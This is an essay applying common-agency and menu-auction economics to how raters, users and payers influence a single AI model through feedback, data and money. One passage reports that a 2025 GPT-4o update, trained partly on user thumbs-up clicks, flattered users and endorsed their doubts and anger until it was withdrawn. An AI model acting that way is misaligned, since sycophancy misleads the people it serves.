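# Training Feedback and Payments as Ways for Many Parties to Influence One AI System

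## Background: several parties, one agent, and two ways to influence it

Economists use the term common agency when several parties (the principals) try to influence the same decision-maker (their agent). Lobbying is the standard example. Steelmakers want a government to tax imported steel, carmakers want it not to, and both offer campaign money to get their way. *Common Agency and Coordination* (Dixit, Grossman and Helpman, 1997) gives other examples from politics, such as legislators who respond to voters, contributors and party officials, or the policy-making body in Brussels that deals with several sovereign governments.

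A popular AI model is in much the same position. By September 2026, OpenAI's ChatGPT had more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and 2.5 million businesses used the company's products, according to Sina's *OpenAI宣布ChatGPT周活跃用户超12亿，AI加速走向工作场景* (2026). These users want different things. A lawyer may like long, heavily qualified answers, while a student may want two sentences. Each can ask for a style in a given conversation, but training changes the model for everyone.

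Some people also grade the model's answers as a job. Schwartz (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has Quality Raters, AI Trainers*, relaying a report by the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI has "AI trainers" who do for it roughly what Google's quality raters do for search. Recruiters were offering attorneys $400 an hour to teach and grade models, according to PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026). The money flows in the opposite direction from lobbying, where the people who want influence pay the one who decides.

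### Principals, agents and payments

The word "principal" has a narrower meaning in some writing about AI than it does in common agency. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026) gives the usual definition from economics and law, in which a principal delegates authority to an agent whose actions may then depart from the principal's interests. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its model Claude to behave, uses the word for those whose instructions Claude should give weight to and on whose behalf it should act. It lists Anthropic, the businesses that build on its platform, and users, but not raters. In common agency, anyone who tries to influence what the agent does is a principal, with or without a right to give it orders. Steelmakers that try to influence the government are principals, for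 example, even though they never appointed it. Raters are also principals in this sense, as are users who click "thumbs down".

For most purposes, the agent is the model together with the company that trains it. People want to change the model's behavior, but the company chooses which signals count and how much.

Companies already have a way to settle conflicts between instructions. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes a chain of command in which each instruction from OpenAI, a developer or a user has a level of authority, and the instruction with the higher level prevails. This ordering applies when the model is in use, whereas training feedback changes the model itself beforehand.

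Payments are the form of influence that economists understand best. A payment is a transfer, in which one party gives up something and another gains it. *Reform for Sale*, by Lefebvre and Martimort, surveys models of lobbying in which each interest group offers the policy-maker a schedule of how much it will pay for each possible decision. The policy-maker accepts some or all of the offers and then decides. The payments need not be bribes. Dixit and colleagues mostly have in mind implicit, and therefore legal, offers of campaign support.

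To say whether such a contest ends well, one needs a way to describe what money is worth to each side. The simplest assumption is quasilinear utility: a party's utility equals the value of the outcome minus a constant times the money it pays. In symbols, principal *i* gets

*U*ᵢ = *v*ᵢ(*a*) − *k*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

where *a* is the agent's action, *v*ᵢ(*a*) is what that action is worth to the principal, *c*ᵢ is the payment, and *k*ᵢ is how much a dollar matters to that principal. The agent's utility has the same form, with the payments added. Suppose a tariff is worth 10 to the steelmakers (in millions of dollars, with every *k* equal to 1), that it costs the government 1 in lost votes, and that the steelmakers pay 3 for it:

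- Steelmakers: 10 − 3 = 7
- Government: −1 + 3 = 2

If the payment rises to 4, the figures become 6 and 3, and the total stays at 9. Money here transfers utility from one party to the other at a fixed rate, a case economists call transferable utility. The rate need not be one to one, but it has to stay the same however much money has already moved.

The value of an extra dollar often depends on how much money a party already has. For a firm near bankruptcy, losing the last million hurts far more than losing the first. Utility is then non-transferable, meaning that money can still change hands but no fixed rate links what the payer loses to what the receiver gains. Dixit and colleagues think this describes most economic settings.

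### Two meanings of "efficient"

Economists use the word "efficient" for two standards. An outcome is Pareto efficient if no feasible change would make someone better off without making anyone else worse off. It is surplus-maximizing if it gives the largest sum of everyone's gains, measured in one unit such as money.

The example also includes carmakers, who get 6 from cheap imported steel and 0 under a tariff. We assume for now that no one can make payments. With the tariff, the steelmakers, the carmakers and the government get 10, 0 and −1. Without it, they get 0, 6 and 0. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient, because switching from either one to the other hurts somebody. Only the tariff maximizes surplus, with a total of 9 rather than 6. A botched tariff that gave the steelmakers 5 and the other two the same as the good tariff would not be Pareto efficient, because switching to the good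 tariff would help the steelmakers and hurt nobody.

Now suppose all three parties can pay one another freely. Starting from no tariff, the steelmakers can offer 6.5 to the carmakers and 1.5 to the government in exchange for a tariff. The steelmakers keep 2, the carmakers have 6.5 instead of 6, and the government gains 0.5. Everyone is better off, so "no tariff" is no longer Pareto efficient. With quasilinear utility and no limits on who can pay whom, similar payments can make everyone better off whenever an action doesn't produce the largest surplus, so the Pareto-efficient actions are the same as the surplus-maximizing ones.

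Without money, Pareto efficiency is very easy to satisfy. An action is Pareto efficient if even one person prefers it to every alternative, because any other action would leave that person worse off. A model with a billion users could have a great many Pareto-efficient ways of answering a question, including some that almost everybody dislikes.

Dixit and colleagues' general theorem shows only that, in a particular kind of equilibrium, the action is Pareto efficient for the principals and the agent; people outside the game may still lose. They get a stronger result for quasilinear utility, and only when each payment lies strictly between zero and the most that the principal could pay. The action then maximizes the surplus measured in money, which is a weighted sum of the parties' welfare, with each party's stake divided by how much a dollar matters to it. This weighting favors parties to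 whom a dollar matters little, usually the rich.

### How ratings reach a model

People's judgments influence a language model mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides the method into three steps.

The developer first needs a model that can follow a request. A newly trained language model only continues text, so the developer trains it further on questions paired with good answers until it replies with answers of the same form.

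Then people judge what the model writes. In the most common setup, a rater sees two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Raters can also score a single answer, say from 1 to 5, or give it a thumbs up or down. Some interfaces ask how strong the preference is. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale, with a strong preference for one answer at each end. But Lambert notes that these ratings were reduced to a binary signal, A or B, before training.

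The developer pools these choices and fits a reward model to them. This is a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, set out the usual formula, known as the Bradley–Terry model. If *r*(A) and *r*(B) are the scores of two answers, then

probability that a rater prefers A to B = 1 / (1 + *e*^−(*r*(A) − *r*(B)))

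Equal scores mean an even split. If A scores one point higher, about 73 raters in 100 would choose it, and if A scores two points higher, about 88 would. Fitting the reward model means finding the scores that make the raters' actual choices as likely as possible.

A point of reward therefore reflects how often raters choose one answer over another, but not whether the 73 cared a little and the other 27 cared a lot. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method treats raters as interchangeable and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. When people want different things, fitting the model still resolves the conflict, even though no one has chosen a rule for doing so.

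In the last step, the language model writes answers to a large set of prompts, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that high-scoring answers become more likely. A penalty keeps the language model from changing too much, since the reward model only roughly approximates what people want.

Human ratings are one of several inputs to training. Developers also train models on tasks where a program can check the answer, and they use AI judges in place of some human ones. Lambert says the proportions are unknown for the latest models. The developer decides how to combine these inputs, and OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the choice of reward signals and their relative weights shape the trained model's behavior. In April 2025, as part of a larger update to GPT-4o, OpenAI added a signal based on thumbs-up and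 thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users. The updated model flattered people and endorsed their doubts and anger, and OpenAI began to withdraw it within days. The company suspected that several changes, including the new signal, had together caused the problem. Ordinary users' ratings can therefore be used directly in training, although Lambert notes that some companies use such clicks only to evaluate their models.

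### Contributing data

Users also influence a model by supplying text for it to learn from. OpenAI improves ChatGPT by training it further on people's conversations unless they opt out, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. OpenAI does not train on business customers' material unless they choose to share it. Those who do can give the company evaluation and fine-tuning data as well as feedback.

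Raters judge what the model has already written, while data contributors can add new material, such as a worked solution, a contract, or a conversation in a language the model handles badly. A lawyer who can only rate must wait for the model to produce a decent clause before rewarding it, while one who contributes data can supply the clause. When a model is trained on example answers, it learns to reproduce them piece by piece. When it is trained on comparisons, it learns which of two whole answers is better, and so also what to avoid.

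In practice the two overlap. OpenAI warns that if a user who has opted out of training still clicks thumbs up or thumbs down, it may train on the whole conversation along with the rating.

Sharing data looks more like paying than giving a rating does, because data can be valuable to the developer and a business can withhold it. But unlike someone who spends money, someone who shares a document still has it. They give up privacy, or the advantage of being the only one who has the document, and the developer's gain may be unrelated to that loss.

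### A payment beside a rating

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) apply common agency directly to language models in *Common-agency Games for Multi-Objective Test-Time Alignment*, treating objectives such as helpfulness or harmlessness as principals. As the model writes, each objective adds an incentive to the possible next words, and the model favors the words with the largest total. Each incentive is subtracted from the payoff of the objective that offered it, just as a payment would reduce a lobbyist's payoff. But the incentives are reward points inside an algorithm, so nobody gives anything up, and a single user sets how much each objective matters. The method may well be a good way to balance one person's several aims, but it does not show what happens when many people with their own interests try to influence the same model.

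For those people, the comparison with payment is imperfect. Laboratories pay for ratings because the information is valuable, but the developer keeps that information whether or not the model ends up doing what the rater wanted. A rating therefore compensates nobody, unlike the steelmakers' money, which compensates a government for the votes it loses.

It is less clear whether raters can set conditions the way someone offering a payment can. A rater who always marks down long answers is in effect offering a reward for short ones, and training responds to that pattern. But the rater has made no commitment, and one person's ratings have little effect in a pool of thousands.

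| | Payment | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Does it cost the giver? | Yes, the full amount | A little time and effort; professional raters earn money for it |
| Does the receiver keep something of value? | Yes, money to spend on anything | The developer keeps useful data, but no compensation for what it does |
| Can the giver promise it in return for a specific action? | Yes, with a stated amount for each action | Only loosely, through a habit of rewarding some outputs and not others |
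| Is it in a common unit? | Yes, though a dollar matters more to some people than to others | No; one person's "5" or thumbs-up need not mean what another's does |

In 1986 the economists Douglas Bernheim and Michael Whinston showed that the outcome can be efficient when principals compete through schedules of payments, which they called a menu auction. Some steps of their argument rely on payments in ways that ratings have no obvious way to replace. The many people who share one AI model influence it mostly through feedback that they neither pay nor bid for, so they may not be able to reach an efficient outcome. If they cannot, the options are to charge them for influence, count their ratings as votes, or give them tokens that they can use only to buy influence.

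## How competing payments can lead to an efficient outcome

A builder bidding for a large government contract may offer to do all or part of the job, with a different price for each version of the design, so its bid is a list of offers. Bernheim and Whinston (1986), in *Menu Auctions, Resource Allocation, and Economic Influence*, used such lists to model contract bidding, lobbying, bribery and tipping, where regular diners compete for a waiter's attention. Their main result about these menu auctions is that when the offers have a certain simple form, the agent receiving them chooses the action with the largest total surplus, even though each principal making offers pursues only its own interest.

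### The game and truthful schedules

The game has three steps:

1. All the principals, at the same time and independently, give the agent a schedule that states a payment for each possible action. A payment can be zero but not negative, so a principal cannot fine the agent for doing something it dislikes.
2. The agent adds up the offers for each action, subtracts what the action costs it, and chooses the action that leaves it with the most.
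3. Each principal pays what it offered for that action. The offers for other actions lapse.

The schedules and the agent's choice form an equilibrium if no principal could do better by changing its own schedule while the others keep theirs.

The result concerns truthful schedules. With *v*ᵢ(*a*) again standing for what action *a* is worth to principal *i*, and a dollar mattering equally to everyone, suppose the principal ends up with a net gain of *u*ᵢ after paying. Its schedule is truthful if its offer for every action is

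*c*ᵢ(*a*) = *v*ᵢ(*a*) − *u*ᵢ, or zero if that is negative

The principal in effect chooses a gain to keep and offers everything above it, so it is equally happy with every action for which it offers money. Its offers are "truthful" only about differences in value. If one action is worth 3 more to the principal than another, the principal offers 3 more for that action, but the offers need not reveal what either action is worth in total.

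An equilibrium in truthful schedules always maximizes surplus, which is the principals' total value minus the agent's cost. To see why, suppose the agent chose action *a* although action *b* had a larger surplus. If the agent switched to *b*, each principal's payment would rise by at least as much as its value rose, or fall by no more than its value fell. (The payment can fall by less because offers stop at zero. A principal that would lose 10 from the switch but was paying only 3 can withdraw only 3.) The same is true of the totals, so the agent would earn more from *b* after covering its cost and would not have chosen *a*.

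So an agent who only wants money behaves as if it were adding up everyone's interests, because the payments measure all those interests in dollars. The argument relies on quasilinear utility, because a principal's offers match its values exactly only if each extra dollar costs it the same however much it has already paid.

Suppose that there are two principals and three possible actions, and that the agent does not care which one it takes:

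| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value to principal 1 | 8 | 0 | 6 |
| Value to principal 2 | 0 | 7 | 5 |
| **Total value** | **8** | **7** | **11** |
| Principal 1's truthful offer | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Principal 2's truthful offer | 0 | 4 | 2 |
| **Total offer** | **4** | **4** | **4** |

The agent chooses C, the compromise, and each principal pays 2. Principal 1 keeps 6 − 2 = 4, principal 2 keeps 5 − 2 = 3, and the agent receives 4. These gains add up to 11, the largest surplus available.

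Neither principal can do better by changing its offers. If principal 1 offered less for C, the agent would choose another action. The best of these for principal 1 is A, which also leaves principal 1 with 4. The same reasoning applies to principal 2. The agent is indifferent between the three actions, but it has to choose C in equilibrium. If it chose A, for instance, principal 2 would raise its offer for C by a cent. Bernheim and Whinston treat such ties as a side effect of assuming that money is infinitely divisible.

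These numbers are quick to calculate when there are two principals and the agent has no preferences of its own. Each principal keeps the largest total value minus the most the other principal could get from any action, so principal 1 keeps 11 − 7 = 4 and principal 2 keeps 11 − 8 = 3. Each principal's payment equals the loss its presence causes the other, so in this simple case it matches a VCG payment.

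### Who gets the money

Both payments go to the agent. Principal 2 would have preferred B, and principal 1 pays it nothing for settling for C.

A principal can do much worse than that. In the steel example, a tariff is worth 10 to the steelmakers and costs the government 1, while the carmakers get 6 if there is no tariff. In the truthful equilibrium, the carmakers offer the government all 6 not to impose it. The steelmakers offer 7 for the tariff, which leaves the government with 6 after its cost of 1, matching the carmakers' offer. The government imposes the tariff. The steelmakers keep 3 and the carmakers get nothing, although they would have had 6 if nobody had lobbied. Even so, the tariff produces the larger total surplus.

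The agent's income depends on how much the principals disagree. If A were worth 10 to principal 1 instead of 8, the agent would still choose C, but its income would rise from 4 to 6. Principal 1 would still keep 4. Principal 2 would have to raise its offer for C from 2 to 4 to stop the agent from choosing A, so it would keep only 1. As Bernheim and Whinston point out, a principal that cares more about its favorite action does not in general improve its own position, but it hurts its opponents and enriches the agent.

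The interests of people who make no offers count only as far as the agent cares about them. Bernheim and Whinston consider competing manufacturers that hire the same sales agent. If each firm pays a commission equal to the difference between its price and its cost, the agent chooses the marketing effort that maximizes the firms' combined profit. The firms end up colluding on marketing without any agreement. This outcome is efficient for the firms and the agent, but that efficiency does not take their customers' interests into account.

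Losers can go uncompensated only because the principals can observe the agent's action and pay for it. Lefebvre and Martimort study a policy-maker whose hidden effort makes a reform more likely to pass. Competition between lobbies can still be efficient in this case, but only if the policy-maker pays the groups that the reform hurts. If payments can go only to the policy-maker, the one remaining equilibrium is inefficient.

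### An inefficient equilibrium of the same game

The game with A, B and C has other equilibria. In one, principal 1 offers 7 for A and nothing for B or C, while principal 2 offers 7 for B and nothing for A or C. The agent chooses A. Principal 1 keeps 1, principal 2 gets nothing, and the agent collects 7. The total is 8, which is 3 less than the maximum.

Neither principal can profitably fix this alone. Either one would have to offer at least 7 to get C, which is worth only 6 to principal 1 and 5 to principal 2. Principal 2 could win B by offering slightly more than 7, but B is worth only 7 to it. Principal 1 cannot offer less for A, because the agent would switch to B.

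Both principals and the agent could be better off. If principal 1 offered 4 for C and principal 2 offered 3.5, the agent would choose C and collect 7.5, leaving the principals with 2 and 1.5. But neither offer works without the other, so each principal has good reason not to make one if the other does not.

Bernheim and Whinston opened their analysis with an example of this problem. Two bidders compete for an object that the seller can split into two parts, and the best outcome gives each bidder the part it values more. Four of the six equilibria they list are inefficient. In one, the seller never splits the object because neither bidder offers anything for a single part. In another, both bidders make offers for the whole and for each part, but their offers for the parts they value more are too low to affect the outcome, and each ends up with the part it values less. They argue that adding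 some uncertainty does not reliably help, because a bidder may have no reason to make a serious offer for an option if its rival never makes one.

Competition in payments therefore does not guarantee efficiency. The efficiency result applies to truthful equilibria, so its practical value depends on whether people would reach one.

### Why expect truthful offers?

Bernheim and Whinston give two main reasons. The first is that a principal loses nothing by being truthful, because whatever the others offer, at least one of its best replies is a truthful schedule. Any best reply can be made truthful by keeping the payment for the action the agent chooses and resetting every other offer to the amount that gives the principal the same net gain, or to zero if that amount is negative. The agent will then either keep its choice or switch to an action for which the principal has raised its offer, and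 the principal is equally well off in both cases.

In the example, a single truthful reply is enough to break the bad equilibrium:

- Principal 1 is keeping 1 from A, so its truthful schedule adds an offer of 5 for C. The agent still prefers 7 for A, and principal 1 loses nothing.
- Principal 2 can now get C by adding 2 to that offer. It keeps 3, where before it had nothing. Its truthful schedule is 4 for B and 2 for C.
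- Principal 1 no longer has to match an offer of 7 for B. It cuts its own offers to 4 for A and 2 for C, and the two have arrived at the good equilibrium.

However, principal 1 gains nothing from its first move until principal 2 responds. If working out a full schedule takes any effort, or if principal 1 has not thought of C, it may as well leave things as they are. The argument shows that truthful offers are safe, but not that anyone has a positive reason to make them.

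The second reason is that principals may talk to one another. An equilibrium is coalition-proof if no group of principals can jointly change their offers in a way that benefits its members and that no smaller group within it would then want to abandon. The second condition is needed because the agreements are not binding. Bernheim and Whinston prove that every truthful equilibrium is coalition-proof, and that every coalition-proof equilibrium gives the principals the same gains as some truthful one. With only two principals, coalition-proofness rules out any equilibrium that is worse for both than another. This excludes the bad equilibrium, where the principals get 1 and 0 when they could have 4 and 3.

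With three principals, the test also rules out equilibria that are very good for one of them. In another of their examples, one action is worth 10 to each principal. A second is worth 16, 13 and 0 to principals 1, 2 and 3, and a third is worth 0, 0 and 13. In one equilibrium, principal 2 pays 13 for the second action, while principal 1 pays nothing and keeps 16, its best possible outcome. But principals 2 and 3, who both end up with nothing, could agree to pay 3 each for the first action and reduce their other offers to 6. Each would then keep 7.

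This argument is stronger than the first because it shows that the principals have a reason to leave the bad equilibrium. It also requires more of them, since they have to find each other, work out a better set of offers, and trust that the others will follow through. The agent has no reason to help, at least in the two-principal example, where it earns 7 in the bad equilibrium and 4 in the good one. A few trade associations with offices in the same city could probably coordinate like this, but a large crowd of strangers could not.

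Laboratory evidence is mixed. Kirchsteiger and Prat (1999), in *Common Agency and Computational Complexity*, point out that truthful schedules are hard to compute. They describe a simpler "natural" equilibrium, in which each principal offers money for at most one action, as in the bad equilibrium above. They ran an experiment on a game where the two kinds of equilibrium lead to different actions. The agent chose the natural equilibrium's action in 65% of matches and the truthful equilibrium's action in fewer than 5%.

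*Games played through agents in the laboratory* (Ensthaler, Huck and Leutgeb, 2020) reports more encouraging results from a related game with several agents, all played by a computer. In theory the outcome should be efficient, and the theory predicted the chosen actions very well, even though people's offers differed systematically from the equilibrium offers. People can apparently reach a good outcome without bidding exactly as the theory prescribes. But the first experiment tested the truthful equilibrium of a common agency game more directly, and that equilibrium did badly.

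### Unequal influence and the price of a tariff

So far a dollar has been worth the same to the agent whoever pays it. In practice some principals can reward an agent more cheaply than others. A broadcaster, for example, can give a politician airtime that costs it little. Suppose that each dollar principal *i* spends is worth *α*ᵢ to the agent. Bernheim and Whinston show that in a truthful equilibrium the agent then chooses the action that maximizes

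*α*₁*v*₁(*a*) + *α*₂*v*₂(*a*) + …

Principals get more weight when the agent values their money more. In the example with A, B and C, let *α*₁ be 1. The agent still chooses C as long as *α*₂ is between 0.4 and 3. Below 0.4, the agent values principal 2's money so little that it chooses A, and above 3, it values that money so much that it chooses B. The chosen action remains Pareto efficient for the principals, leaving payments aside.

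Grossman and Helpman (1994), in *Protection for Sale*, used a weighted sum of this kind to explain tariffs. Industries that have organized a lobby offer campaign contributions in return for protection, and the government cares about both contributions and the welfare of voters. Goldberg and Maggi (1999), in an empirical study also titled *Protection for Sale*, write the government's objective as

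*β* × (total welfare) + (1 − *β*) × (total contributions)

When the lobbies bid truthfully, the government ends up maximizing *β* times everyone's welfare plus (1 − *β*) times the welfare of the lobbies' members. Members appear in both terms, so their gains count in full, while everyone else's count only at the rate *β*. The tariff *t* on an industry's product then satisfies

*t* / (1 + *t*) = (*I* − *m*) / (*β*/(1 − *β*) + *m*) × *z*/*e*

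where *I* is 1 if the industry has a lobby and 0 if it does not, *m* is the share of the population that belongs to some lobby, *z* is domestic output divided by imports, and *e* measures how strongly imports respond to price. Organized industries get protection, and they get more of it when they are large relative to imports, because their owners then gain more from a higher price. They get less when imports respond strongly to price, because a tariff then does more damage. For industries without a lobby the formula gives a negative number, which means a subsidy for imports. If every industry has a lobby and every citizen belongs to one, the demands cancel out and the result is free trade.

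Goldberg and Maggi tested the formula on American non-tariff trade barriers from 1983 and found that it fit the pattern across industries reasonably well. They estimated *β* at about 0.98, so a dollar of gain to someone outside the lobbies counted as much as about 98 cents of gain to a lobby member. Suppose that half the population belongs to a lobby, domestic output is four times imports, and *e* is 2. An organized industry would then get a tariff of about 2%, compared with 200% if *β* were 0.5.

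This is decent evidence that governments weigh organized interests slightly more than others. It is little evidence of whether lobbies make truthful offers, because Goldberg and Maggi got the same tariffs when they replaced the menu auction with a simpler bargaining model in which all the parties agree to maximize their joint surplus. The efficiency result also covers only the available actions. Grossman and Helpman discuss why lobbies may sometimes prefer the government to transfer income through trade policy even when more efficient means are available.

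### When the agent has private information

Bernheim and Whinston assume that the principals know one another's values. Principal 1 can offer exactly 2 for C only if it can work out what principal 2 will offer for B and C. Bernheim and Whinston consider this assumption a good approximation in construction, where contractors usually have a fair idea of their rivals' costs. The agent needs to know much less, since it only has to compare the offers. But the principals also have to know what each action costs the agent, and the agent has an incentive to exaggerate these costs.

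*Menu Auctions under Asymmetric Information* (Martimort and Stole, 2025) gives the first general analysis of the case where only the agent knows its own preferences. In the model, the agent chooses an amount, such as how much of a public good to supply, and agents differ in their cost per unit, *θ*. The principals know how common each cost is but not the cost of the agent they face.

A principal that wants more of the action now has a dilemma. If it pays enough to persuade a high-cost agent to do more, it must also pay more to a low-cost agent that would have settled for less. Economists call this extra income an information rent. To limit it, the principal offers less than the action is worth to it. Suppose that each unit is worth *s* to the principal. With complete information, a truthful schedule would pay *s* for each extra unit. Here, at the amount that an agent with cost *θ* will choose,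 the principal pays only

*s* − *F*(*θ*)/*f*(*θ*), or zero if that is negative

where *F*(*θ*) is the share of agents with costs below *θ* and *f*(*θ*) measures how common costs near *θ* are. The deduction is large when many cheaper agents would collect the extra payment too.

A single principal would also make this deduction. With several principals, each makes it separately and ignores the harm that a less active agent does to the others. Martimort and Stole compare this to the tragedy of the commons, with the agent's rent as the shared resource that the principals overuse.

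When principals want opposite things, the deductions can push the agent toward extreme choices. Martimort and Stole describe a legislator who divides a budget between two groups with equal stakes. With complete information, the groups' efforts cancel out, and a mildly biased legislator splits the budget slightly unevenly. When only the legislator knows the bias, each group concentrates its money on legislators who already favor it. A legislator who would otherwise have split the budget into one third and two thirds now gives all of it to the favored group.

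The game again has many equilibria, and it is harder to choose between them. Martimort and Stole concentrate on one that is continuous and easy to compute. They show that all the others involve the same kind of underpayment, and that the agent does worse in a class of equilibria with gaps in the range of actions. But they know of no version of coalition-proofness for this setting, so the best argument for expecting a good equilibrium is unavailable here. *Decomposing Common Agency* (Feng, 2026) studies a related model where each principal controls a separate outcome. It finds that offers that are each the best reply to the others may still not form an equilibrium, because no way of breaking the agent's ties suits all the principals.

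The number of principals matters as well. Suppose that a group of principals together value each unit of the action at 4, that costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and that the agent's cost is 0.5. Suppose also that the agent supplies one more unit for every extra dollar per unit that it is offered. With complete information, the principals would together raise the action by 4 units, however many of them there were. In the equilibrium that Martimort and Stole focus on, the result depends on how many principals share the total:

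| Number of principals | Value per unit to each | Payment per extra unit from each | Total increase in the action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.5 | 3 |
| 4 | 1 | 0.5 | 2 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

A concentrated interest has more influence than a dispersed one with the same total stake. With eight principals, none of them finds it worthwhile to pay, so the agent does what it would have done without payments.

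## Efficiency when money is not worth the same to everyone

Bernheim and Whinston proved their result for principals who value every dollar equally, however many they have. Dixit and colleagues consider this assumption acceptable for studying a single industry but not for studying governments, much of whose work is moving money between richer and poorer people.

Suppose a policy-maker wants to maximize the sum of everyone's utility. If an extra dollar adds as much to a millionaire's utility as to a poor person's, moving money between them leaves the sum unchanged, so the policy-maker has no reason to care about inequality. If the policy-maker also gives extra weight to groups that lobby, a dollar counts for more when they hold it, and the model predicts that the government will leave everyone else with only enough to subsist. The model does not determine how the favored groups divide the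 money.

These predictions no longer hold if each extra dollar matters less to people the more they already have. Each further dollar taken from a group then harms it more than the last, and at some point the government stops taking.

### The model and its efficiency result

Dixit and colleagues write a principal's utility as *U*ᵢ(*a*, *c*ᵢ), which falls as its payment *c*ᵢ rises. The agent's utility is *G*(*a*, *c*), which rises with each payment in *c*, the list of all the principals' payments. Both functions are continuous but can otherwise have any shape, and anyone may like or dislike any action. The game has the same steps as before, but principals may now face a limit on how much they can pay.

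Proposition 1 describes an equilibrium from the position of one principal. If the others' schedules stay fixed, principal *i* can obtain action *a* for a payment *c* as long as the agent does at least as well as it would without principal *i*:

*G*(*a*; *c* plus the others' offers for *a*) ≥ the largest value of *G*(*a*′; the others' offers for *a*′) over all actions *a*′

In equilibrium, each principal gets the combination of action and payment it likes best among those that meet this condition. No principal therefore overpays, in the sense that the agent would be just as well off if any one principal withdrew its offers and the others kept theirs. In the earlier example with actions A, B and C, the agent received 4 and could also have received 4 from either principal alone.

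By Proposition 2, a principal still loses nothing by being truthful. But a truthful schedule is no longer just the value of each action minus a constant. Suppose that the principal ends up with utility *u*ᵢ. For each action, one has to find the payment *φ*ᵢ(*a*) that would leave it with exactly that utility:

*U*ᵢ(*a*, *φ*ᵢ(*a*)) = *u*ᵢ

Economists call this payment a compensating variation because it exactly cancels the benefit of getting a better action. For each action, the principal offers *φ*ᵢ(*a*), but never less than zero or more than its limit.

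Take a principal whose utility is

*U* = *v*(*a*) + √(income − *c*)

and whose income is 100. Three actions are worth 0, 1 and 2 units of *v* to it, and it ends up with a utility of 10. Its truthful offers are 0, 19 and 36, since 1 + √81 and 2 + √64 both equal 10. It offers 19 for the first unit but only 17 more for the second, because a person who has already paid 19 feels the loss of each further dollar more.

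Proposition 3 makes truthful equilibria easier to calculate. In general, one would have to solve for every principal's whole schedule at once, but a truthful schedule depends on only one unknown number, *u*ᵢ. The agent chooses its best action given all the schedules, and for each principal, the agent's utility must equal the most it could get if that principal paid nothing.

By Proposition 4, the action and payments in a truthful equilibrium are Pareto efficient for the principals and the agent. To prove this, suppose that replacing the equilibrium action *a* and its payments with another feasible combination, action *b* and payments *d*ᵢ, would make one of them better off and none of them worse off.

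1. Every principal is at least as well off with *b* and *d*ᵢ as in the equilibrium. Its truthful offer for *b* is the payment that would leave it exactly as well off, or its limit if it cannot pay that much. So *d*ᵢ is no larger than what the principal was already offering for *b*.
2. The agent could therefore have chosen *b* and collected at least *d*ᵢ from everyone. It chose *a*, so *b* with the payments *d*ᵢ is no better for the agent than the equilibrium.
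3. The one who gains must then be a principal. But that principal could have offered *d*ᵢ for *b* itself. The agent would have had no reason to refuse, because the others' schedules already offered at least their share. The principal missed a better reply, so *a* was not an equilibrium after all.

The proof never adds one person's utility to another's, so it holds without quasilinear utility, but every step needs payments. In the first step, a principal that is no worse off cannot be paying more than its truthful offer, because paying lowers its utility. In the second, the agent would prefer the larger payments because it values money. The third requires a principal that can promise a specific sum for a specific action. A version of the proof that replaces payments with ratings would need a substitute for each of these properties.

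Dixit and colleagues extend the result to a government that also cares about people who do not lobby. If the government's utility rises even slightly with the utility of every citizen, then no other policy could help one citizen without hurting another, given what the lobbies pay. But a government that cares very little about some people can leave them with very little and still satisfy the condition.

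### Non-transferable utility, transferable money

Dixit and colleagues describe their setting as one of non-transferable utility, although money changes hands throughout. Other economists use the term for settings with no payments at all. *Information-Credible Stability in Matching with Incomplete Information* (2025), for example, uses it to mean that partners cannot use side payments to change what each gets from a match, so a new match has to benefit both partners directly.

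*Monotone Comparative Statics for Equilibrium Problems* (2022) uses a clearer term, "imperfectly transferable utility", for situations like that of a worker and a firm agreeing on a wage. The wage affects the utility of both, but one side's gain need not equal the other's loss. The same is true of the principals and agent in the 1997 model.

With the square-root formula, the rate at which utility turns into money is not constant. A principal with an income of 100 dollars delivers 19 dollars to the agent by giving up one unit of utility, 17 dollars by giving up a second, and 15 dollars by giving up a third.

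### Equal preferences and unequal offers

The rate also differs between people. The table gives the most that two people with this formula would pay for a preferred action, depending on how many units of *v* it adds:

| Extra value of the preferred action | Most that someone with income 16 would pay | Most that someone with income 100 would pay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 19 |
| 2 | 12 | 36 |
| 3 | 15 | 51 |
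| 4 | 16 | 64 |

Suppose the poorer person prefers action A by 1 unit, the richer person prefers B by 1 unit, and the agent cares only about money. The poorer person offers 7 for A. The richer person matches this with 7 for B, though they would have offered up to 19, and the agent chooses B. If the two swapped incomes, the agent would choose A, even though neither person's opinion of the actions had changed. Both outcomes are Pareto efficient.

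The poorer person would lose even if they cared four times as much. They would then offer everything they have, which is 16, and the richer person would still be willing to pay more.

So people with equally strong preferences but different incomes buy unequal influence, and this is the main objection to letting people pay for decisions that affect everyone. The objection does not depend on comparing the strength of two people's feelings, which may be impossible and which the theorem does not require. The same person, with the same preference, would pay up to 7 with an income of 16 and up to 19 with an income of 100.

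Quasilinear utility does not remove the problem either, since the agent's choice can still give more weight to people who value a dollar less. If the stakes in the example were tiny, the richer person's preference would count 2.5 times as much as the poorer person's.

How unfair this is depends partly on who receives the money, which in a menu auction is the agent. In the contest over A and B, the poorer person ends up with a utility of 4 and the richer one with about 10.6. A coin toss would give them 4.5 and 10.5 on average, so the poorer person would prefer it. If the agent instead gave the 7 dollars to the poorer person, that person's utility would be about 4.8, and both would be better off than with the coin toss. However, people who expected this transfer would change their offers, so the same result can't be assumed.

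Income also makes it less clear which action is best. *Pareto efficient combinatorial auctions* (2020) explains that when people value a thing more as they get richer, they would demand more to sell it after an auction than they would have paid for it beforehand. The square-root formula produces the same gap. Someone with an income of 16 would pay at most 7 to get their preferred action, but if they already had it, they would want at least 9 to give it up.

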